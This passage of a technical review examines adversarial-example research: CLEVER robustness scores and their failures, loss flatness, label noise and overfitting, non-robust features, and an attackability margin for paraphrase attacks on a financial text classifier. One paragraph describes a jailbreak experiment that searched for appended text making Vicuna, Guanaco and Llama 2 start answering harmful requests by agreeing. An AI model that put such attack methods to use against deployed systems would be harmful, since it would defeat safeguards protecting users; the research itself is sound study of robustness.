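The sampling may explain part of CLEVER's error. In 3,072 dimensions, practically all points drawn uniformly from the radius-5 ball used here lie more than 4.9 from its centre. CLEVER therefore measured slopes almost entirely at points far beyond the nearest misclassified inputs.

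### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow showed that the CLEVER score can be wrong by any amount. The counterexample puts an ordinary network behind a staircase function that rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Images usually have about that many levels already, so the network works as before and is just as easy to attack. But the output is constant between the jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every randomly sampled point, and the image gets the highest possible score.

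CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not have, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. For one CIFAR-10 image and one target class, CLEVER samples about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is below 0.2 per cent. The estimated Lipschitz constant is therefore almost always zero, although the true one is enormous. The estimate fails, but the theorem relating margins to Lipschitz constants still holds.

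Computer rounding can create flat steps by accident, for example when a unit in the network saturates. CLEVER does not flag this, so a good score could mean either that the model is robust or that the method has failed. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for developers who can see inside the model. CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities. Its many random samples are also likely to fall outside a small masked region around the image. For a known staircase, they round the image and then use the gradient of the network behind the staircase.

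They tested this on an ImageNet network with two defences that mask gradients. With the runner-up class as the target, the defences no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with image compression.

This reply answers the objection for masks that the developer knows about, a case in which Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. It does not help with unnoticed masks, and using logits does not prevent saturation in earlier layers. The reply also does not address the excessive scores for Inception-v3, which occurred without deliberate masking. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still describes CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

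### Flatness in the weights and in the inputs

A loss is flat in the inputs if it changes little when only the image changes slightly, and flat in the weights if it changes little when only the weights change slightly. Only flatness in the inputs directly concerns evasion attacks, but many researchers have hoped that flatness in the weights would also indicate robustness.

In a linear model, sensitivity to changes in the weights is closely related to sensitivity to changes in the inputs. The output is a sum of weights times inputs, so raising one input by 1 per cent has the same effect as raising its weight by 1 per cent. In a deep network, a changed pixel affects every layer in turn, so the correspondence is no longer exact.

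The evidence on weight flatness is mixed. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites work by Stutz and colleagues in which adversarially robust models had lower curvature in the weights. But *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites other studies in which flatness poorly predicted how well robustness carried over to new data. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), sharper models were often more robust, although the paper measured robustness to average changes rather than to attacks.

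Flatness scores can mislead partly because different sets of weights can produce the same classifier. In a network with the common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, doubling one layer's weights and constants and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but alters the curvature. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that adding up the curvatures can also mislead, because positive and negative ones cancel.

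Measuring flatness with respect to the inputs avoids the problem of equivalent weights, but the usual plots show very little of the neighbourhood around an input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around an image along the gradient and one random direction, and treats a flatter surface as a sign of greater robustness. The plot covers two dimensions of a 3,072-dimensional input space, and if the gradient is masked, both directions may miss nearby errors.

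### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness to make the curvature in the weights comparable between networks. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a simplified version for the weights w of the last layer. They call it relative sharpness, because high values mean a sharp loss:

relative sharpness = ‖w‖² × (sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight)

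For cross-entropy at a single image this becomes

relative sharpness = ‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the list of features that the last layer receives and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The sum measures how uncertain the network is. With two classes it is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal, 0.095 when one class has 95 per cent, and 0.0002 when one has 99.99 per cent.

This version of relative sharpness does not use the correct label, so a confident wrong answer counts as just as flat as an equally confident right one. The score can also differ between classifiers that output identical probabilities. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights changes no probability but can make the score arbitrarily large.

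Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten reduces relative sharpness by a factor of about five billion for a two-class image with a logit margin of 3, without moving the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues applied factors from 0.25 to 50 to trained networks and measured the loss along fixed attack paths. With large factors, the loss stayed almost flat around the image and then rose suddenly. This is expected because a large factor makes the loss nearly zero where the correct class has the highest logit and very steep where it doesn't. As the factor grows, the point where the loss starts to rise therefore approaches the decision boundary, and further flattening cannot move it past the boundary.

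Without any scaling, images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider flat regions around them. The score may therefore help to rank the images given to one model, much as the logit margin can. But the attack in this experiment had a Euclidean limit of only 0.025, and about 90 per cent of test images were still classified correctly under attack.

### Flat regions around adversarial examples

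In *The Uncanny Valley*, the same researchers (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had measured relative sharpness during stronger attacks. They attacked four common types of image classifier (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing. They call the flat region at the end the uncanny valley.

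The uncertainty term explains this path. As an attack proceeds, a two-class network might first assign 95 per cent probability to the correct class, then 50 per cent to each class at the boundary, and finally 99.99 per cent to the wrong class. If the feature vector keeps the same length, relative sharpness rises about fivefold and then falls to 1/475 of its starting value. Anyone who treated flatness as a sign of safety would trust the attacked image far more than the original. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the image near the boundary, where sharpness is high, so whether an adversarial example looks sharp or flat depends on when the attack stops.

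Adversarial training moved the valley farther away but did not remove it. Walter and colleagues trained versions of WideResNet with limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 12/255, images reached the valley later on networks trained with the smaller limits than on an ordinary network. On networks trained with limits above 5/255, images stayed in sharp regions under that attack, but a 50-step attack with a limit of 24/255 moved them into flat regions too.

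The effect was weaker in language models. The researchers tested versions of Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 with about seven billion weights on 100 harmful requests. The attack searched for text that, when added to a request, would make the model begin its answer by agreeing. On average, Vicuna's loss became sharper and then slowly flatter, Guanaco's showed less of this pattern, and Llama 2's stayed comparatively sharp. Some individual attacks on each model followed the full pattern.

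Walter and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks would find flat regions in these models too, because text cannot change by tiny amounts and the available attacks were weak. The experiment does not test that explanation. Another possible reason is that a language model often has several reasonable next words, which keeps the uncertainty term high even after a successful attack.

### When a low score gives a guarantee

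Walter and colleagues (2025) also prove a bound on how much the loss can rise within a given distance of an image. The bound depends on relative sharpness, a Lipschitz constant for the layers that compute the features, and a term that allows for changes in the curvature. Because of this last term, the guaranteed radius stays finite even when relative sharpness is zero. They conclude that flatness gives local robustness around the points where it is measured, but not global robustness.

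Opazo found an error in the theorem when it is applied to a whole dataset. The theorem leaves out the slope of the loss, on the assumption that it is zero once training reaches a minimum. But at a minimum only the average slope over the training data has to be zero, so individual examples can have nonzero slopes that cancel out.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two belong to class 1 and the third to class 0, so the best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. For a class 1 example, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the published formula allows. The slope term missing from the formula accounts for nearly all of the increase. The predicted label does not change, so the counterexample disproves the formula's limit on the loss without producing an adversarial example in the usual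 sense.

Omitting the slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo shifted the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 networks in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3 per cent of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1 per cent, the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term.

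A valid guarantee has to include the slope at the point and a limit on the curvature throughout the neighbourhood. Weng and colleagues prove one in their reply to Goodfellow. If γ is the logit gap, b is its slope at the image and a is the greatest curvature anywhere in a ball around the image, the label cannot flip to the target class within a distance of

2γ / (b + √(b² + 2aγ))

as long as this distance lies inside the ball. Xu and colleagues' estimate for missed pedestrians has the same form, but uses the curvature along the attack's path rather than a limit for the whole ball.

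A zero gradient guarantees little by itself. With γ = 2 and b = 0, the formula gives a safe distance of 0.45 if the curvature never exceeds 20, but only 0.045 if it can reach 2,000. If the curvature has no limit, the formula guarantees no safe distance. Weng and colleagues estimate the greatest curvature by sampling, so their second-order score is also an estimate and can miss a sharp bend, just as the original score can miss a steep slope.

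Opazo's corrected version uses the same formula without sampling, where γ is the permitted rise in the loss and b is the slope of the loss in the features. The curvature limit is a quarter of the largest squared distance between any two classes' weight vectors, which is easy to compute exactly. If the loss at an image is 0.05, for example, any rise smaller than 0.64 leaves the correct class with more than half the probability, so the predicted label cannot change.

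The corrected bound held in all 71,680 measurements on the five networks. It was nearly exact for tiny changes to the features, but for a change of 1 per cent of their length it was typically 38 times the actual rise in the loss. Because the bound covers only changes to the features, a developer who wants a safe distance in pixels must divide the safe distance in the features by a proven limit on how fast they change with the image. Such limits are very loose for ordinary networks.

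## Overfitting as a cause of adversarial examples

Overfitting is a common explanation of adversarial examples. On this account, a network that fits every training point, including the odd ones, bends its decision boundary into the wrong places, which makes it vulnerable to attack. Sutton and colleagues' finding that training and test images are about equally vulnerable does not rule this out, because a misplaced boundary endangers every image near it, whether or not the network trained on that image.

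### How one wrong label endangers its neighbours

Overfitting best explains adversarial examples when training labels are wrong. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A network that fits this label classifies that photograph as a dog. If another cat photograph is close enough to it, an attacker can turn the second photograph into the first with a small change, and the network will classify the result as a dog.

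Networks often fit wrong training labels and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that such a model can still be vulnerable to attack almost everywhere. Their theorem assumes that much of the data falls into compact groups, each with only one true class, and that every training label has the same chance of being wrong.

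Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common groups, each small enough to fit in a ball of radius ρ, and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. A random training image then has a one in 10,000 chance of being a mislabelled member of a given group. With 76,000 training images, each group contains 7.6 mislabelled ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.0005. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that all 100 groups contain at least one. In that case, an attacker who may change an image by 2ρ can reach a mislabelled point from anywhere in the data, because no two points in a ball are more than 2ρ apart.

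A classifier can have adversarial examples even when its test error is zero. Sanyal and colleagues describe one that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. These errors are isolated points, so random noise would almost never land on one, and a gradient-based search would have no slope to follow. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial examples exist, but not that an attack could find them.

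Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about groups. They showed that for any data confined to a bounded region, and any classifier that fits all the noisy training labels, at least a quarter of new inputs are vulnerable once the training set is large enough. They proved this by covering the region with small balls, keeping those that hold a good share of the data, and showing that each probably contains a wrongly labelled training point.

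A large enough training set can be impossibly large, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.2, covering every possible MNIST image takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate is 10⁷⁸⁴. Yet the effect already appears in experiments with 50,000 training images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments do not fit the theorem either. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately mislabelled part of the training data and trained a DenseNet121 to fit it. With 70 per cent of the labels wrong, the attack succeeded on about 80 per cent of images when it could change each number in the image by up to 0.001. With only 10 per cent wrong, the same success rate needed a limit of 0.004. Quadrupling the limit therefore made up for having a seventh as many wrong labels. If the data filled k dimensions, balls four times as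 wide would cover 4ᵏ times as much, so 4ᵏ would have to equal 7. That would make k only 1.4, and photographs surely vary in more ways than that.

A better theorem would need further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal prove that if the data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and still have almost no adversarial examples within a quarter of the sphere's radius. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion noisy examples. The training points are so far apart that the small error regions around the mislabelled ones contain almost no new data, even when expanded by the distance an attacker can move.

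The strong effect in experiments must therefore depend on how the real data are arranged and on how networks fit a wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which vulnerability depends on the type of model. The inputs are points on a line, each close to a whole number, and the true class depends on whether certain binary digits of that number include an odd or even number of ones. A learner limited to rules of this kind can't make an exception for a single mislabelled point, so it fails to fit some training labels but classifies all new points correctly, even under attack. A learner that may use any set of intervals can fit each wrong label by cutting out a tiny interval around it. It can fit all the training data and still make no errors on new points, but any set of intervals that fits all the training data is vulnerable on at least 10 per cent of the data.

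Adversarially trained networks behave somewhat like the first learner. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images that these networks misclassified and found that some were mislabeled in the original datasets. The networks also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels, which partly explains why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

Mistakes by human labellers seem to do less harm than these experiments suggest. Paleka and Sanyal found that human mistakes reduced robustness less than the same number of random errors. People probably mislabel mostly ambiguous pictures, which already lie near the true boundary. Random errors do nearly as much harm as errors placed by a poisoner if the training set and the attack are slightly larger.

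*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that when a model benignly overfits noisy data, its error under attack can grow without limit, even if the true function changes at a limited rate. However, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an analysis of this kind by Hao and Zhang relies on assumptions that effectively reduce the network to a linear model. Overfitting is also not always benign. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) found that a ResNet overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

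### A residue that random tests average away

A model can have the same weakness even if all its training labels are correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a simplified linear model that predicts a number. Each input has one informative coordinate, with variance γ, and d irrelevant ones, each with variance 1. The correct output is the informative coordinate divided by √γ. In the training data, the correct output is always 1, and the irrelevant parts of the examples all have length √d and are orthogonal to one another.

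The learner adds up multiples of the training examples to get its weights, as gradient descent from zero does in any linear model. Each example adds some of the informative direction and an irrelevant part of its own. Averaging over many examples keeps the shared signal and shrinks the irrelevant part, but never removes it completely. Ranade and Sahai call what remains the nuisance residue.

In the running example, γ = 100 and d = 50,000. With n = 100 training examples, weights that give the signal its full strength also have a residue of length √d/(γ√n) ≈ 0.224. On a random new input, the contributions of the 50,000 irrelevant coordinates mostly cancel, so the residue typically adds an error of about 0.224 to a correct output with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error is 0.05.

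An attacker can choose the changes so that nothing cancels. Suppose the attacker may shift the irrelevant coordinates by 0.1 each on average (as a root mean square), which leaves the correct output unchanged. The largest possible change in the model's output is

0.1 × √d × length of the residue = 0.1 × 224 × 0.224 = 5

or five times the standard deviation of the correct outputs. A random shift of the same size typically changes the output by only 0.022. The ratio between the two is √d, the factor by which Fawzi and colleagues found random noise to be less efficient than an attack on a flat boundary.

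This model does far worse on its training data than on new data, so it has not overfitted in the usual sense. Its output on every training example is 6 instead of 1. The training examples contain the same irrelevant parts that make up the residue, so those parts don't cancel there either. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting and prove that with so few examples, any accurate set of weights built from the training data must have large training errors. The next table, calculated from their formulas, compares these weights with ones that fit the training data exactly.

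| With 100 training examples | Exact fit to the training data | Signal at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Output on each training example (correct: 1) | 1 | 6 |
| Mean squared error on new inputs | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Typical output change after a random shift of 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Largest output change after a shift of 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |

The exact fit looks safer only because all its outputs are too small. The second set of weights is the first multiplied by six, so if the task were to classify inputs by the sign of the output, the two models would have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial examples, even though one fits its training data perfectly and the other misses by 5 every time. In this setting, how closely a model fits its training data doesn't predict where an attacker can succeed, because vulnerability depends on the size of the residue relative to the signal.

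More data shrinks the residue, but slowly. In this example, 100 training examples are enough for a mean squared error of 0.05, but keeping the attacker's effect below 1 takes 2,500. The large errors on training examples can also reveal which examples the model trained on, which is a privacy risk.

The setting is artificial because the model is linear, the irrelevant parts are exactly at right angles, and the training examples are fixed in advance. Ranade and Sahai report that the pattern of training and test errors persists when the training examples are random, but this does not show that the same residue explains adversarial examples in deep networks.

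### Linear classifiers with more parameters than they need

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, describe a similar weakness in classifiers. An attack is consistent, in their terms, if it changes the model's answer without changing the correct one. For a linear rule, this means that the change must be at right angles to the true weights. Call the learned weights ŵ, and the part of them at right angles to the true weights ŵ⊥. A consistent attack on the input x exists if the attacker may make a Euclidean change of at least

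|ŵ · x| / ‖ŵ⊥‖

This is again a margin divided by a slope, but the slope covers only directions that don't change the correct answer. The part ŵ⊥ plays the same role as the residue.

In high dimensions, even a small ŵ⊥ can make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose that inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates and a typical length of 1, and that the learned weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The classifier then mislabels only 4.5 per cent of new inputs. But by the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, an attacker who may change an input by 0.1 can flip the classifier's label for 57 per cent of inputs without changing the correct answer. In their setting, even the best possible learner never reaches a correlation of exactly 1 from a limited amount of data per dimension, so some vulnerability would remain without any overfitting.

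Vilucchio and colleagues tested whether extra parameters make classifiers more vulnerable to attack, as many researchers expected because a more flexible model can fit more noise. In their model, the observed features derive from a smaller number of hidden variables, which the attacker could change. They trained the classifiers adversarially with the best settings. Over the range they plotted, adding parameters reduced the total error under consistent attacks, but the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The total error is the sum of these errors and those that exist without an attack, so the extra parameters must have made the classifiers more accurate on unaltered inputs.

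Both trends reverse when the number of parameters is extremely large. The classifier makes more ordinary errors, which raises the total number of errors but leaves fewer correct answers for an attacker to overturn. A study that counts only the errors caused by an attack could therefore rate a model as more robust because it had become less accurate. More training data reduced every kind of error.

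Extra parameters can also protect the classifier in this model. Some of the extra features do not depend on the hidden variables, so the classifier can fit the training data partly through weights on those features, which the attacker cannot exploit. This protection would be weaker against an attacker who could alter the observed features directly. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same trends in a small two-layer network trained on the same kind of data, but their theory does not cover networks that learn their own features.

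### What a network can learn from attacked images

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues published an experiment that is hard to reconcile with overfitting as the main cause. They altered each training image until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. For example, they labelled a picture of a cat as a ship once the network classified it as one, although it still looked like a cat to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

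In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 62.0 per cent of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The visible content of the training pictures cannot explain this score, because a picture of a cat was equally likely to have any of the wrong labels. The second network could only have learned from the small changes that the attack had made. If those changes had merely exploited mistakes that the first network had memorised, the second network would have learned nothing about real ships from them. The changes must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of ships.

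A stricter version of the experiment uses the next class on the list as the wrong label, so every cat is labelled "deer". Visible content then predicts the label perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would call every cat a deer in the test and score zero. The new network scored 33.4 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues use the term "non-robust features" for patterns that help predict the class of new images but that a small change to an image can reverse. A network that uses these features is vulnerable because it has learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice. This is not overfitting, because the patterns carry over to new data.

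The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. In 2019, Nakkiran replied with attacks designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this work. Networks trained on the resulting images scored 11.3 per cent on clean images when the training labels were random wrong classes, and 7.8 per cent when each label was the next class on the list, so the attack's changes to the images contained almost nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs.

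To find out how common bugs are, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They then measured how much an attack on the first network changed the average output of the other four. A value of 1 means the other networks' output changed as much as it typically differs between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means it hardly changed, which indicates a bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10.

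| Largest change to any number in the image | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited bugs, but at the common limit of 8/255 nearly all used features that the networks shared. An image's input margin is the size of the smallest successful attack on it. A score that ranks images by their distance to the boundary may therefore often measure the distance to the nearest bug, even if the attacks people usually test use shared features.

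Sharpness-aware training looks for weights around which the loss is flat by training the network on slightly altered weights that raise the loss. It made bugs much rarer but did not make the features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average change of 0.013 per number, the same as after ordinary training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Flatness therefore protected against only one of the two kinds of adversarial example, which may help explain why studies of flatness and robustness disagree.

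Bugs are not necessarily memorised training points. Networks that fit the same wrong label would probably share the error region around it, so this measure could count an attack on that region as using features. The retraining experiment is a better test of memorisation, because a memorised mistake would not help a new network classify clean images.

Comparing these results with those on label noise requires attacks of the same strength. At a limit of 1/255, or about 0.004, the ordinary network of Crawford and colleagues still classified 66.5 per cent of images correctly, while the DenseNet trained with 10 per cent wrong labels classified only about 20 per cent correctly. The networks and attacks differ, but a gap this large suggests that fitting random wrong labels makes a network considerably more vulnerable than it would otherwise be.

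In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, ordinary training on the altered images gave 42.2 per cent accuracy under attacks of size 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for ordinary training on the original images. Changing the data alone had made the network more robust. At 8/255, however, accuracy was only 2.0 per cent, while full adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent. Most successful attacks at that size again used non-robust features, which the network had extracted from the altered images.

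### Training on images that never repeat

A direct way to rule out memorisation is to train a network on so much data that no image has to be repeated. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) did this with computer-generated drawings of curves, 60 by 60 pixels each. The network had to decide whether a curve crosses itself. The program that drew the curves also computed their labels exactly, so none were wrong.

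A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million drawings, each used once, classified 98.75 per cent of new drawings correctly. An attack with a Euclidean size of 0.15, which is very hard for a person to spot, reduced its accuracy to 12.86 per cent.

Without an attack, the network's errors were mostly understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated each drawing's distance from the true boundary by adjusting the drawing program's settings until the curve gained or lost a crossing. About 53 per cent of the misclassified drawings were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6 per cent of all drawings. The attack, however, worked on almost any drawing, including ones in which the curve clearly crossed itself.

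Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to drawings that the program could have produced. Even at its most effective setting, this attack left accuracy at 94.8 per cent. The ordinary attack had succeeded by producing images with faint pixel patterns that never occur in the data. Training had not determined how the network should classify such images. By this account, the weakness comes from regions where the network had no data, and more drawings of the same kind would not fill them.

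Training on drawings with Gaussian noise reduced the errors under attack by about 90 per cent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, and the attack was less than twice as large. About 3 per cent of the noisy copies would cross a flat boundary 0.15 away, enough for training to push the boundary back. The CIFAR-10 attacks that defeated noise training were more than ten times as large as the noise.

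Simple line drawings are much less varied than photographs, and Kindermans and Staats found that their remedy became harder to apply as the number of dimensions grew. Still, the experiment shows that a network can be vulnerable almost everywhere even with correct labels, no repeated images and very good accuracy on new data.

### Boundaries that are too simple, and crowded features

Sanyal and colleagues suggest a cause that is nearly the opposite of overfitting. Standard training favours simple decision boundaries, which can separate the classes while running too close to some of the data. In one of their constructions, a straight line classifies almost all new points correctly but always leaves some open to attack, while a boundary that looks more complicated leaves none. They also observed that adversarial training produced more complex boundaries in real networks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy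 under attack improved when they trained with finer labels, which gave the network more distinctions to learn. Neither change should help if memorising too much detail were the only problem.

Adversarial examples may also arise because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies such networks. The directions for different concepts cannot all be at right angles, so increasing the evidence for one concept also affects the scores of others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small changes whose side effects all favour the same wrong class.

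In small networks built to have this kind of crowding, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the directions alone. The calculation does not involve memorised training points. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same attacks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means an identical direction. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 per cent when their arrangements differed to 98 per cent when they were alike. The researchers conclude that crowding is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

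### Overfitting during adversarial training

A network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, can learn to resist attacks on those images while becoming worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes a network less robust, according to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*.

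Wrong labels could contribute to this. An ordinary network fits a cat mislabelled as a dog if it outputs "dog" at that single point. In adversarial training, the network must output "dog" for every allowed change to the picture, so fitting the label creates an error region that covers all of those changes. If the attacker can change a picture by up to ε, a correctly labelled picture is then vulnerable if it is within 2ε of the mislabelled one, instead of within ε. Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the wrong labels. Longer training might remove that protection, but their experiments did not test this.

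A developer deciding when to stop adversarial training needs to test attacks on images the network has not trained on. Gradient scores from the training images can be misleading, as they were in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

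## Predicting which texts a paraphrase can flip

Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so researchers usually call a change to a text small if it keeps the meaning. Counting changed letters would be a poor substitute, since deleting "not" removes three letters and reverses a sentence's meaning. An attack experiment therefore needs an automatic way to check that a change keeps the meaning.

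One way to define a small change to a text is to fix the allowed word replacements in advance. *S-GBT* (2026), which certifies text classifiers, gives each word a set of synonyms and lets the attacker keep the word or swap it for one of them. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, allowed versions. Another way is to compare whole sentences using a separate model, which turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The change counts as small if the two embeddings are close together.

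Random typos and random paraphrases serve as noise, and a paraphrase chosen because it fools the model serves as an attack. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that random noise is easy to apply to characters or words but difficult to apply to sentences, while attacks tend to target the words that most influence the prediction. Paraphrases have no standard noise distribution like the Gaussian. Each person or program rewords text differently, so the model's error rate on paraphrases of a text depends on who or what produced them.

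### The attackability margin

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses an attack on a classifier, called the target. A separate model, called the proxy, is used to measure whether the meaning has changed. The attacker wants a paraphrase that hardly moves the proxy's embedding but pushes the target's score across the decision boundary. The budget η is the largest distance the proxy's embedding may move.

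To use calculus, they treat the text as if it could change continuously in certain rewording directions. A small step u moves the proxy's embedding by J_P u and the target's by J_M u, where J_P and J_M are tables of slopes. The target's last layer is linear with weights w, so its score changes by w · J_M u. The sensitivity of a text x is the largest change in score per unit of movement in the proxy:

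sensitivity(x) = the largest value of |w · J_M u| / ‖J_P u‖ over all rewording directions u

The attackability margin is then

Z(x) = margin(x) / sensitivity(x)

where the margin is the gap between the two classes' scores. In this approximation, a paraphrase within the budget can flip the prediction if and only if η × sensitivity is larger than the margin. Z is therefore the smallest budget at which a flip becomes possible.

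This is the same ratio of margin to slope as in the image scores, but the slope covers only directions in which rewording can move the text, and the proxy measures the distance. A classifier may be extremely steep in a direction that no paraphrase produces, but that steepness does not affect Z.

In an invented example with two sentences, changing the verb and changing the word order move the proxy's embedding at right angles to each other.

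| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (gap between the logits) | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 73% |
| Change in the gap per unit of proxy distance, new verb | 6 | 1.2 |
| Change in the gap per unit of proxy distance, new word order | 8 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity, using the best mixture of both | 10 | 2 |
| Attackability margin | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The best mixture for A changes the gap by √(6² + 8²) = 10 per unit, so an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can reduce A's gap by 4, which is enough to flip it. The same budget can reduce B's gap by only 0.8, which is too little to flip B, even though the classifier is less confident about B than about A.

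The original text's margin can also mislead. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that a language model's average output over randomly perturbed versions of a prompt can be far from its output for the original prompt. If random typos reduced A's gap from 3 to 1 on average, the original gap would overstate A's protection even against noise.

### A bound on the share of attackable texts

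Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also bound the share of texts that an attacker can flip. They define an attackability index λ\*, the largest squared movement of the target's whole embedding per squared unit of proxy distance. If w has length 1, the score cannot move farther than the embedding does, so the sensitivity is at most √λ\*. For any cut-off Λ, an attackable text must then have either a margin below η√Λ or an index above Λ:

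share attackable ≤ share with margin below η√Λ + share with λ\* above Λ

For example, if η = 0.2 and Λ = 25, then η√Λ = 1. If 12 per cent of texts have margins below 1 and 5 per cent have an index above 25, at most 17 per cent are attackable. The bound, like the flip condition, applies to the linear approximation.

### Tests on financial sentences

Their target was FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and their proxy was a small sentence-embedding model. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly and obtained the rewording directions in two ways. One method blends each word with others from the vocabulary and computes the slopes, so it needs no paraphrases. The other treats each real paraphrase as a direction, using paraphrases from the attack that Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, built on the language model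 GPT-4o. After filtering, 185 sentences remained, with a median of 35 paraphrases each.

With the second method, the rank correlation between Z and the smallest proxy distance at which a paraphrase flipped the label was 0.58 across 184 sentences. Z also predicted whether a sentence's label would flip within the median budget, with an AUROC of 0.91.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Z was tested on the same paraphrases used to calculate it. A paraphrase at distance d that flips the label has moved the score by at least the margin. The sensitivity is then at least margin/d, so Z is at most d, apart from a small numerical correction and flips to a class other than the closest rival. This arithmetic nearly guarantees the experiment's result that every flip occurred at a distance greater than Z, which the paper attributes instead to the classifier's response levelling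 off.

A real forecast would use one set of paraphrases to predict the effect of another, or use the method that needs no paraphrases. The paper tests neither approach against actual flips. It also doesn't compare Z with the margin alone, so we can't tell how much the sensitivity adds to the prediction.

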